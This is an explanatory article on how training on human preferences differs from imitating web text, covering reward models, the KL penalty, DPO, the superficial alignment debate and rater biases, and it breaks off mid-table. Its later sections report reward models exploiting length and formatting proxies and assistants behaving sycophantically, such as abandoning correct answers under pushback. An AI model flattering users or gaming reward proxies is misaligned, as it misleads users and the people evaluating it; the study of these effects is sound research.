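# Training on human preferences compared with imitating web text: how raters improve a model's answers and narrow their range

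## Imitating web text and learning from human judgements

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Developers usually build one in two phases. They first train it to predict text in a huge corpus, mostly web pages, which produces a base model. They then train it further, partly on people's judgements of its answers, to produce an instruct model, the kind behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. The second phase makes the model far more useful, but the same few steps also teach it the tastes of the people who judged its answers and often leave it giving fewer different answers.

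### Predicting the next token

Language models work in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. *Out of One, Many* (2022), a study of OpenAI's model GPT-3 as a tool for social science, gives the example of "Can you come", after which the model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one. After "Can you eat", the reverse would be true. To write a longer passage, the software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. Language models produce all their text this way, including the polished answers of an instruct model.

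Pretraining sets the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token. At each position in the corpus, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a token given 50% and 4.6 for a token given 1%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, over trillions of tokens in recent models. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If a phrase continues one way in 70% of documents and another way in 30%, the best prediction is 70% and 30%. A model that gave the more common continuation 100% would have infinite loss whenever the other one appeared.

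This procedure does not specifically train a model to answer questions. On the web, a question may precede a good answer, nine more questions on a homework sheet, or a quarrel on a forum. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might bring in theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how the text would continue on "a random webpage". Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3 was also likely to respond to the same request by writing more phrases like it.

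Actual outputs look much the same. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) printed several from GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more requests for stories. Another prompt showed a piece of code and asked what the list C was for, and GPT-3 supplied four multiple-choice options, A to D, as an exam paper would. The team chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and noted that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. The model was therefore able to answer, but whether a user saw an answer depended on chance.

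### Why "median internet text" misleads

People sometimes say that a base model writes median internet text. The phrase is right about one thing, which is that pretraining does little to favour good writing over ordinary writing beyond the choice of corpus. But a median is a single point in the middle, and a base model samples from the whole range of text that fits its prompt. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this as a formula:

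p(u|c) = ∫ p(u|c,z) · p(z|c) dz

Here c is the text so far, u is what comes next, and z is everything about the writer that the text leaves unstated, such as beliefs, mood and aims. The formula amounts to picking a writer who could plausibly have produced the text so far, then writing what that writer would write next. Many writers could have produced a bare question, but far fewer could have produced a prompt that opens like a chapter of a physics textbook, and the continuation of that prompt will tend to read like a physics textbook. The prompt therefore selects part of the range. Ouyang and colleagues held a small contest in which two of the team each spent an hour looking for the opening text that would best get GPT-3 to follow instructions.

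If a base model kept to the middle of the range, its own output would be more predictable than human writing, as measured by the model's probabilities. Kang and colleagues tested this on conversations ranging from Reddit threads to task-oriented dialogues, with base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For the base models, human replies and their own samples were about equally predictable. For the instruct versions, their own output was very predictable and human text much less so. The theory behind the formula, however, assumes that the corpus represents human writing and that the model has learned it fully, and no real model meets either condition exactly.

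*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why an assistant should not faithfully reproduce the range of text it was trained on. If half of all people believe some misconception, a model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. Likewise, a coding assistant should recognise common mistakes but write like the rare good programmer. On this view, the base model already has what the assistant needs, and later training has to select from it.

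### From demonstrations to rewards

The InstructGPT models of Ouyang and colleagues are still the standard example of how that selection works. The team started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors.

The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, called demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some written by the contractors themselves. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these demonstrations uses the same next-token training as before. The model still learns by imitation, but the answers it imitates were written by a few dozen people trying to be helpful.

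Judging answers is often easier than writing them, so the next step takes less work per item. The contractors, now acting as raters, ranked four to nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 paired comparisons, each showing which answer the rater preferred.

From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired contests, links the numbers to the choices:

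P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point for A makes it 73%, and a lead of four points makes it 98%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards affect the predictions, so adding ten points to every answer changes none of them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the demonstrations averaged zero. A gap in reward measures how consistently raters choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. A trivial improvement that nearly every rater notices produces a larger gap than an important one that raters disagree about.

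### Optimising against the reward

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper. The language model answers new prompts, about 31,000 of them in InstructGPT's case, with no human in the loop. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process would sooner or later find strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore add a charge for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model from which this step begins. The quantity to maximise is

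average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero when the two models agree completely, and it grows as the new model comes to favour answers that the reference model rarely gave. The weight β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two purposes for this KL penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it protects diversity against mode collapse, in which a few answers take most of the probability.

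This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The first factor is the answer's probability under the reference model. If that probability is zero, it stays zero however high the reward. The second factor grows exponentially with the reward, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong one in the model. A large β makes this factor vary less between answers and keeps the new model close to the reference model, while a small β lets the reward dominate. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one still has to divide by the total, usually written Z(x), to make the probabilities sum to one.

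This solution is optimal because the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a reliable reward model is hard to train. Rafailov and colleagues therefore devised direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. They solved the formula above for r and substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels. The resulting training rule raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

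RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning. At least in 2022, the whole second phase of training was small. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put it at under 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and described it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. This fits the first factor of the formula, since reweighting can only promote answers the reference model could already give. The share has probably grown since. For the 32-billion-parameter Think version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the later training took about nine of the 56 total days.

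### Entropy, temperature and two kinds of diversity

Suppose a model asked to name a grey cat only ever answers Ash, Smoky, Luna or Pebble. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over these four names. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign changed. If each name has a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four options. With Ash at 70% and the others at 10% each, it is 1.36 bits. With Ash at 97% and the others at 1% each, it is 0.24 bits, and a user who asks ten times will probably get Ash every time.

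Temperature is a setting that users or developers can change without retraining the model. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the model that gives Ash a 70% probability, a temperature of 0.5 raises that to 94%, a temperature of 2 lowers it to 47%, and a temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged. The order of the names never changes, and no temperature will produce a fifth name. In longer answers the setting acts on every token, so a high temperature also lets in more bad tokens, and at very high temperatures the text becomes incoherent.

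Output diversity can mean how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, or how much they vary from one prompt to another. A model that always suggests Ash for a grey cat, Coal for a black dog and Snowy for a white rabbit has only the second kind, while a model that draws evenly from the same four names for every animal has only the first. Entropy on a single prompt measures only the first kind, and it reflects differences in wording, so ten rephrasings of one idea can score high.

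### Rewards without raters

InstructGPT shows the effect of human raters fairly clearly, because the feedback in its later training came from one small group of people. Instruct models of 2025 and 2026 also learn from other sources. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three current sources of reward: human feedback; automatic checks, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution; and rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies to an answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) finds signs of rubrics, AI judges and programmatic checks in developers' recent reports on large-scale training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further than most by dropping the conventional reward model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It uses rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to check. For the rest,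 the model being trained also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics and a minimal set of human annotations.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed public record, including the data for every stage. Its instruct model was preference-tuned on about 260,000 prompts, using pairs of answers that can be made without human raters. In one kind of pair, the answer from a large model is automatically "preferred" and the answer from a small model "rejected". In another, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged the answers. Reinforcement learning followed, with automatic checks and an AI judge for general chat. Human taste may still have influenced the model indirectly through the judge, and it certainly did at the end, when the team chose between versions partly by a "vibe test", trying them out and seeing which they liked.

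The web-text side of the comparison has changed as well. The Olmo 3 base model went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, of which only about 27% came from web pages. Around 6% was instruction data and 8% was worked reasoning, most of it written by other models. Ettinger and colleagues included this material to prepare the model for the second phase, and in their test it raised the base model's scores in every group of tasks. Web text itself is also no longer written only by people. For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, researchers ran a detector over 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The detector makes mistakes on single pages, but the upward trend across samples is clear. A base model trained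 on such pages picks up some of the habits of instruct models before anyone has tuned it.

The difference between a recent base model and its instruct version therefore reflects the whole second phase of training, except for any part of it that was already included in the first. Attributing any of that difference to human raters requires copies of the model saved between training stages, or training runs that differ only in the feedback.

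## What human judgements add to imitation

Ouyang and colleagues compared the finished 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model with an earlier version that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, and raters preferred the finished model's answers 73% of the time. Both versions had learned from the same demonstrations, and the feedback was nearly all that differed, so most of the gain came from the stage at which people judged answers instead of writing them. This is a little surprising, because a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, while a written answer gives the model hundreds of words to learn from.

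### Why choosing can beat copying

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy demonstrations, including their faults. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that it rewards a model for putting probability on every human-written answer, even the poor ones, and that it treats important and trivial errors alike. Writing "large" where the demonstrator wrote "big" can raise the model's loss as much as getting a date wrong, whereas a rater will usually ignore the synonym and penalize the wrong date.

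Judging also draws on knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, compares this with the finding from memory research that people are much better at recognising a word they saw earlier than at recalling it. Similarly, someone may see at once which of two condolence letters is better and still be unable to write either. A contractor can therefore reward answers far better than any they could write as demonstrations. This advantage disappears when the rater cannot see the fault in an answer, such as one false step in a plausible proof.

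Raters also read a prompt as a request. GPT-3 answered the French prompt about a time-travelling frog with three more story requests. That was a reasonable prediction of a web page, but hardly any rater would choose it over a story. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to work out what the user wanted, to allow for unstated wishes such as wanting the truth, and to skip prompts that were too unclear. The contractors knew the user only through the prompt, so they must sometimes have guessed wrong.

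### The arithmetic of selection

The average benefit of picking the best of several answers, rather than one at random, can be calculated. If all the answers a model might give to one prompt are ranked from worst (0) to best (100), a random answer falls at the 50th percentile on average. If a perfect judge picks the best of N random answers, its expected percentile is 100 × N/(N + 1), because the N answers divide the scale into N + 1 intervals of equal average length, and N of those intervals lie below the best answer. That is the 67th percentile for two answers, the 80th for four and the 94th for 16. Going from 16 answers to 100 adds only about five points.

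Real judges make mistakes. With two answers, the worse one falls at 1/3 of the scale on average and the better one at 2/3. A judge who picks the better one with probability p gets an expected

p · 2/3 + (1 − p) · 1/3 = (1 + p)/3

A judge who flips a coin stays at the 50th percentile, and one with p = 0.73 reaches about the 58th. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other roughly 73% of the time, but agreement is not the same as accuracy. If two raters make independent errors, 73% agreement means that each is right about 84% of the time, which raises the result to the 61st percentile. If they share a bias, they can agree often and still be wrong. The formula also assumes that p is the same for every pair. Raters probably make most of their mistakes on pairs of similar quality, where mistakes matter less, so the true percentile is likely somewhat higher.

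RLHF builds on the gain of eight to eleven points per choice by training a reward model on tens of thousands of choices. Many individual slips cancel when the choices are pooled, and the model can then score any number of new answers. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as another rater would have.

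These percentiles are relative to the model's own answers. If all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong, even a perfect judge can only pick the best of the wrong ones. Selection works when the model's answers vary a lot in quality and some of them are good, which was true of GPT-3.

### Early results: summaries and instructions

Stiennon and colleagues used human preferences to train models to summarize Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on the summaries that posters had written of their own posts. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model to them and trained the models to score well on it. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the posters, the figure was 43%.

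Some of that gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Length explains about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. With length held equal, raters still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time. Cunningham also objects that the posters were not writing to the raters' criteria, so a feedback model could win partly because it had learned what the raters were looking for. This weakens the claim that the model summarised better than people. It weakens the case for feedback less, because a large part of feedback's purpose is to teach a model what readers want.

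InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost any request. The system is now old, but few later developers have published such a clean comparison. With about 40 contractors and the modest datasets described above, Ouyang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers raters preferred to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time (±3 points). On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

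The team hired a second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, to check whether the model had merely learned the quirks of its original raters, most of whom were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The new raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original ones. The result also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 rather than for InstructGPT.

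Other measurements suggest that the model had become better at following instructions, not simply less harmful. When instructed to write respectfully, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, this advantage disappeared, and when instructed to write toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

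The training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage. In the earlier formula, this adds γ · log π(x), averaged over pretraining text x, to the quantity that training maximises. The change reversed the loss on one benchmark and shrank it on the others, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Raising β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably, and scores on the two reading tests never fully recovered.

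### Could a good prompt do the same?

Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a well-chosen prompt of a few hundred words with examples of instructions being followed. Because the prompt closed part of the gap without any training, the result suggests a rival account, in which tuning teaches a model very little and mostly brings out what it can already do.

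In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this account the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples, without preference tuning. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of leading chatbots. They rated its answer at least as good in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% against GPT-4.

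These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, and the models compared were built on different base models. LIMA makes a strong case that a model needs few examples, but choosing and writing its 1,000 examples took a good deal of human judgement. The team took top-voted answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, picked stories by hand from highly upvoted Reddit posts, and wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone. In a separate test with a smaller model, training on unfiltered instead of filtered Stack Exchange answers lowered its score by half a point on a six-point scale.

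In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) went further and dropped training altogether. They first had tuned models write answers, then checked which token the base model ranked first at each position, given the same preceding text. For Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly words like "However" and "Thank", along with refusals and warnings.

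The agreement between the base and tuned models is weaker evidence than it looks, because at every step the base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. The differences are also concentrated near the beginning, where they matter most because a single word such as "cannot" can determine the rest of the answer. If 7% of tokens differ, a 300-token answer contains 21 differing tokens.

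The second half of the study is more persuasive. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three sample questions with model answers, about 1,000 tokens in total. With this prompt before each question, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B scored slightly higher than their official tuned versions, with GPT-4 as the main judge. But the sample answers imitate ChatGPT's style, including its friendly openings and numbered lists. With plainly written examples and no general instructions, Llama 2 7B scored 3.18 out of 5, compared with 4.33 with URIAL. Lin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists comes from human feedback. If so, the prompt indirectly passes on some of the raters' preferences.

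### Replies to the prompting studies

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, largely side with the hypothesis. They found that a base model given sample answers and hints about content could produce answers as similar to a tuned model's as the tuned model's own answers are to each other. They conclude that tuning captures the useful part of what a base model does but does not extend it. The hints came from the tuned model's answers, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a user could get such answers without already having a tuned model. With the URIAL prompt alone, a clear gap in helpfulness remained.

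In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4, using MT-Bench, a standard set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. The tuned version of each model had a higher average score than the base version with URIAL.

| Model and test | Base, no examples | Base, URIAL prompt | Tuned |
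|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, overall, out of 5 (Lin and colleagues) | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B, overall, out of 5 (Lin and colleagues) | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Llama 2 7B, helpfulness on contested questions, out of 5 (Lake and colleagues) | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 70B, MT-Bench, out of 10 (Zhao and colleagues) | – | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4, MT-Bench, out of 10 (Zhao and colleagues) | – | 6.50 | 8.99 |

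Most of the shortfall came in the second turn. GPT-4's base version scored 7.96 on opening questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the tuned model scored 8.96 and 9.03. This is partly because URIAL's examples all stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to the examples, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below its tuned version's 7.73.

Chat scores of this kind may also overstate how good a lightly tuned model is. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84% of the time and the mathematics copy's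 less than 1% of the time. The team also found that, as the training data grew, formatting errors nearly stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the largest training set. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that LIMA and URIAL show only that superficial methods work up to a point.

Much of this dispute turns on what it means for a model to have an ability already. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace that question with a measurable one, which is how much information one has to add to a model to reach a given score. They define

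C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ }

where T is a task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P a program that may use the model. The program can contain a prompt, some training data or a small change to the weights, so very different methods all get a length in bits. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the measured lengths are upper bounds.

Without an added program, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Reaching a pretrained model's best score took much longer programs, often megabytes and in one case several gigabytes. After the second phase of training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores reachable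 and later training shortens the programs needed to reach them.

This is also consistent with the finding of Raghavendra and colleagues, since a short program can be enough for a modest score even when a top score on the same task requires a long one. But a strict version of the hypothesis is wrong, because the best score that any program reached on the mathematics problems with SmolLM3, a small open model, rose from 58.4% before the second phase to 82.8% after it. Part of the increase may come from practice, because the second phase included training problems from the same benchmark.

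The evidence fits a moderate version of the rival account. The base model can already produce much of what people like in a tuned model's answers, and a skilled user can get a fair share of it with a good prompt. The tuned model produces it without special prompting and keeps doing so as the conversation continues. Both approaches rely on human judgement, which comes from the raters in tuning and from the prompt's writer in prompting.

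### How imitation can beat the average writer

None of this means that pure imitation is stuck at the level of the average writer. Cunningham describes several ways past it, of which the simplest is that individual errors cancel. Suppose four people guess the weight of a 100-gram letter at 80, 90, 110 and 140 grams. Their squared errors are 400, 100, 100 and 1,600, an average of 550. The average guess is 105, with a squared error of only 25. In general,

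average squared error = squared error of the average + variance of the guesses

and here 550 = 25 + 525. A model that has learned to predict all four people can do better than a typical one of them by giving the average.

However, a base model sampled at a temperature of 1 reproduces the whole spread of guesses, so its expected squared error is 550, the same as that of a person picked at random. Its error falls below that only when the software narrows the spread, for example by always taking the most probable token or by drawing many answers and averaging them or taking a vote. This may be one reason why settings matter so much for base models. With the temperature at zero and a repetition penalty, Zhao and colleagues got a score of 6.61 on MT-Bench's opening questions from the base version of Mistral 7B without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL.

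Errors cancel out only when they differ from person to person. If most writers share a misconception, it will be the most common answer. Cunningham considers specialisation a more powerful effect. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that imitates whoever usually writes about a subject will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects, though no single writer is both. The effect reverses on subjects where the people who write most know least. On astrology, for example, the model will imitate astrologers.

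Preference tuning can correct for this when raters recognise the better source. But the people who write and judge the answers are rarely specialists, and Cunningham suggests that tuning a model towards them may make it worse at passing on what only experts know.

### Base and tuned models in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of factual recall give some support to that worry. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, entered a competition in which models had to supply facts from memory, such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died. They gave the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, a few completed sentences of the form "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", followed by an unfinished one. They then sampled 64 to 256 completions and kept the answers that recurred. This method scored 0.684 out of 1, while the tuned version,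 with its own detailed prompt, scored 0.568.

The style of prompt does not explain the difference. In a preliminary test on 100 areas, the base model's most frequent answer was right 88% of the time. The tuned model's was right 59% of the time in chat and 58% with the base model's own kind of prompt. At least one of the base model's samples gave the correct figure for 95% of the places, compared with 69% for the tuned model. Khalil and Mourad think the tuned model has forgotten facts. Less varied answers would also make the correct figure appear for fewer places, but would not explain why the most frequent answer is so often wrong. The loss varies between models, and was only 8 points for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral NeMo on the same test.

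Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on mathematics and clinical calculation. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Six of the eight base models solved more clinical problems than their tuned versions when the prompt had no worked examples. The base version of Kimi-K2, the largest model in the study, solved 76.2% of these problems, and the tuned version solved 70.1%.

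The comparison was uneven because the software started each of the base models' attempts with a different first token, which guarantees some variety, while the tuned models got ordinary repeated sampling. The results also depended on the grading program. On one mathematics benchmark, changing it cut a base model's lead from 10.8 points to 0.8. A score for the best of 20 attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is right. A clinician would not need the model if they already knew the answer, and otherwise would be better off with a model whose single answer was more reliable.

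Other comparisons favour the tuned versions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of real-world statistical distributions and found that the tuned model equalled or beat its base version in every family, although all of them scored poorly. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) trained base and tuned versions of three models in the same way to infer what a particular user wanted. The tuned versions started with higher rewards and learned faster, but finished only about 2% ahead on average, so the base models could learn most of what gave the tuned versions their head start from feedback on the task itself.

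Tuned models also seem to make better use of a long answer. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, measured the entropy per token in answers of different lengths. In base models, longer answers often had lower entropy, meaning the text became more predictable as it went on, as happens when a model repeats itself. In most of the tuned models, this relation weakened or reversed. Entropy doesn't distinguish a new point from a digression, so the result doesn't show whether readers would find the extra length useful. But it is evidence against the idea that tuned models write longer answers only by padding them.

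## What raters reward besides quality

Tuned models write longer answers partly because raters are slightly more likely to choose the longer of two. A rater with a few minutes for a pair of answers cannot check every claim, so they judge partly by features they can see at once, such as length, layout and tone. The reward model learns to score these features highly, and optimisation then makes the tuned model produce more of them.

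Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a direct sign of hurried judgement. They asked crowdworkers to mark errors in pairs of answers, and some pairs included an answer to a different prompt. These off-topic answers were no more likely to be false, but the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence the rest of their judgement. When a separate group scored overall quality, a refusal to answer lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less.

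### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced the influence of answer length from raters' choices to the finished model. In one dataset, from OpenAI's WebGPT project, raters compared long answers to open questions and chose the longer one 55.7% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected if length made no difference. But in a reward model trained on these choices, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. After reinforcement learning against that reward model, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

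To see how much of the rise in reward was due to length, the team grouped answers into 20-token length bins and compared old and new answers within each bin. Only 2% of the rise remained. That figure is unreliable because few of the new answers were short enough to share a bin with the old ones. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the new answers closer in length to the old ones, 15% remained. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes replaced raters' judgments, about half remained.

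Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. AI judges standing in for people preferred the resulting answers to those of the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. The judges may have favoured longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text than the length reward did and won only 48% of the time. The team suggests that the KL penalty prevented the model from using easy ways of adding words, such as repetition, so it wrote fuller descriptions instead.

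Raters chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, but the scores from the reward model trained on their choices had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model gave the two answers in most pairs nearly the same score, even after several passes through the data. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most of the cases where raters had chosen the shorter one. Length is easier to learn from noisy choices than factual accuracy is. The reward model had learned little besides length: when the team balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

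These were 7-billion-parameter models trained on public data, and the WebGPT reward model was weak. Stiennon and colleagues had more than three times as many comparisons for their summaries, and length explained only about a third of their gain from feedback. Length's share of the gain probably depends on how much the raters' choices reveal about anything besides length.

### Lists, bold text and other formatting

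Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for one. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that, across nearly 50,000 of these votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Winners also contained more bold text, lists and exclamation marks. These figures alone don't show that voters care about formatting, since a better model may also format more.

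Zhang and colleagues built 200 pairs of answers for each format, such as bold text or lists, by removing that formatting from an answer and keeping everything else. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, favoured the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. In data labelled by GPT-4, the model also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. Replacing human raters with an AI judge can therefore introduce preferences that the raters did not have.

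A reward model can learn to favor lists from very little data. The team trained one on comparisons from which they had deleted every answer with a list, and it picked the list version in 51% of the test pairs. They then added pairs in which the answer with the list always won. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the figure rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. The added pairs probably had such a large effect because the rest of the data contained no lists. Ordinary datasets also contain lists among the losing answers, so the experiment shows how sensitive a reward model can be but doesn't measure how biased a typical one is.

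Models trained on these rewards picked up the bias. Llama 3 8B used more bold text and lists after DPO, even when the reward model was trained on the data without any formatting. Methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training added formatting faster. One round of such training on 20,000 prompts added about as much as ordinary DPO on 60,000. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can change its formatting far more easily than it can improve its content, so formatting is often the quickest way to a higher reward.

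### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it.

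To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the team took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the rater's choice from these features alone and was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

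Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. Truthfulness and agreement with the user conflict only when the user is wrong, and then the result depends on how the reward model weighs them. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation being scored, picking the highest-scoring of many answers gave more truthful results. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from pleasing ones, but its ordinary scores gave the difference too little weight.

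Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, but most studies of raters had not separated this from agreeing with a user who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in three datasets, including HH-RLHF. An AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, recorded whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

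| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
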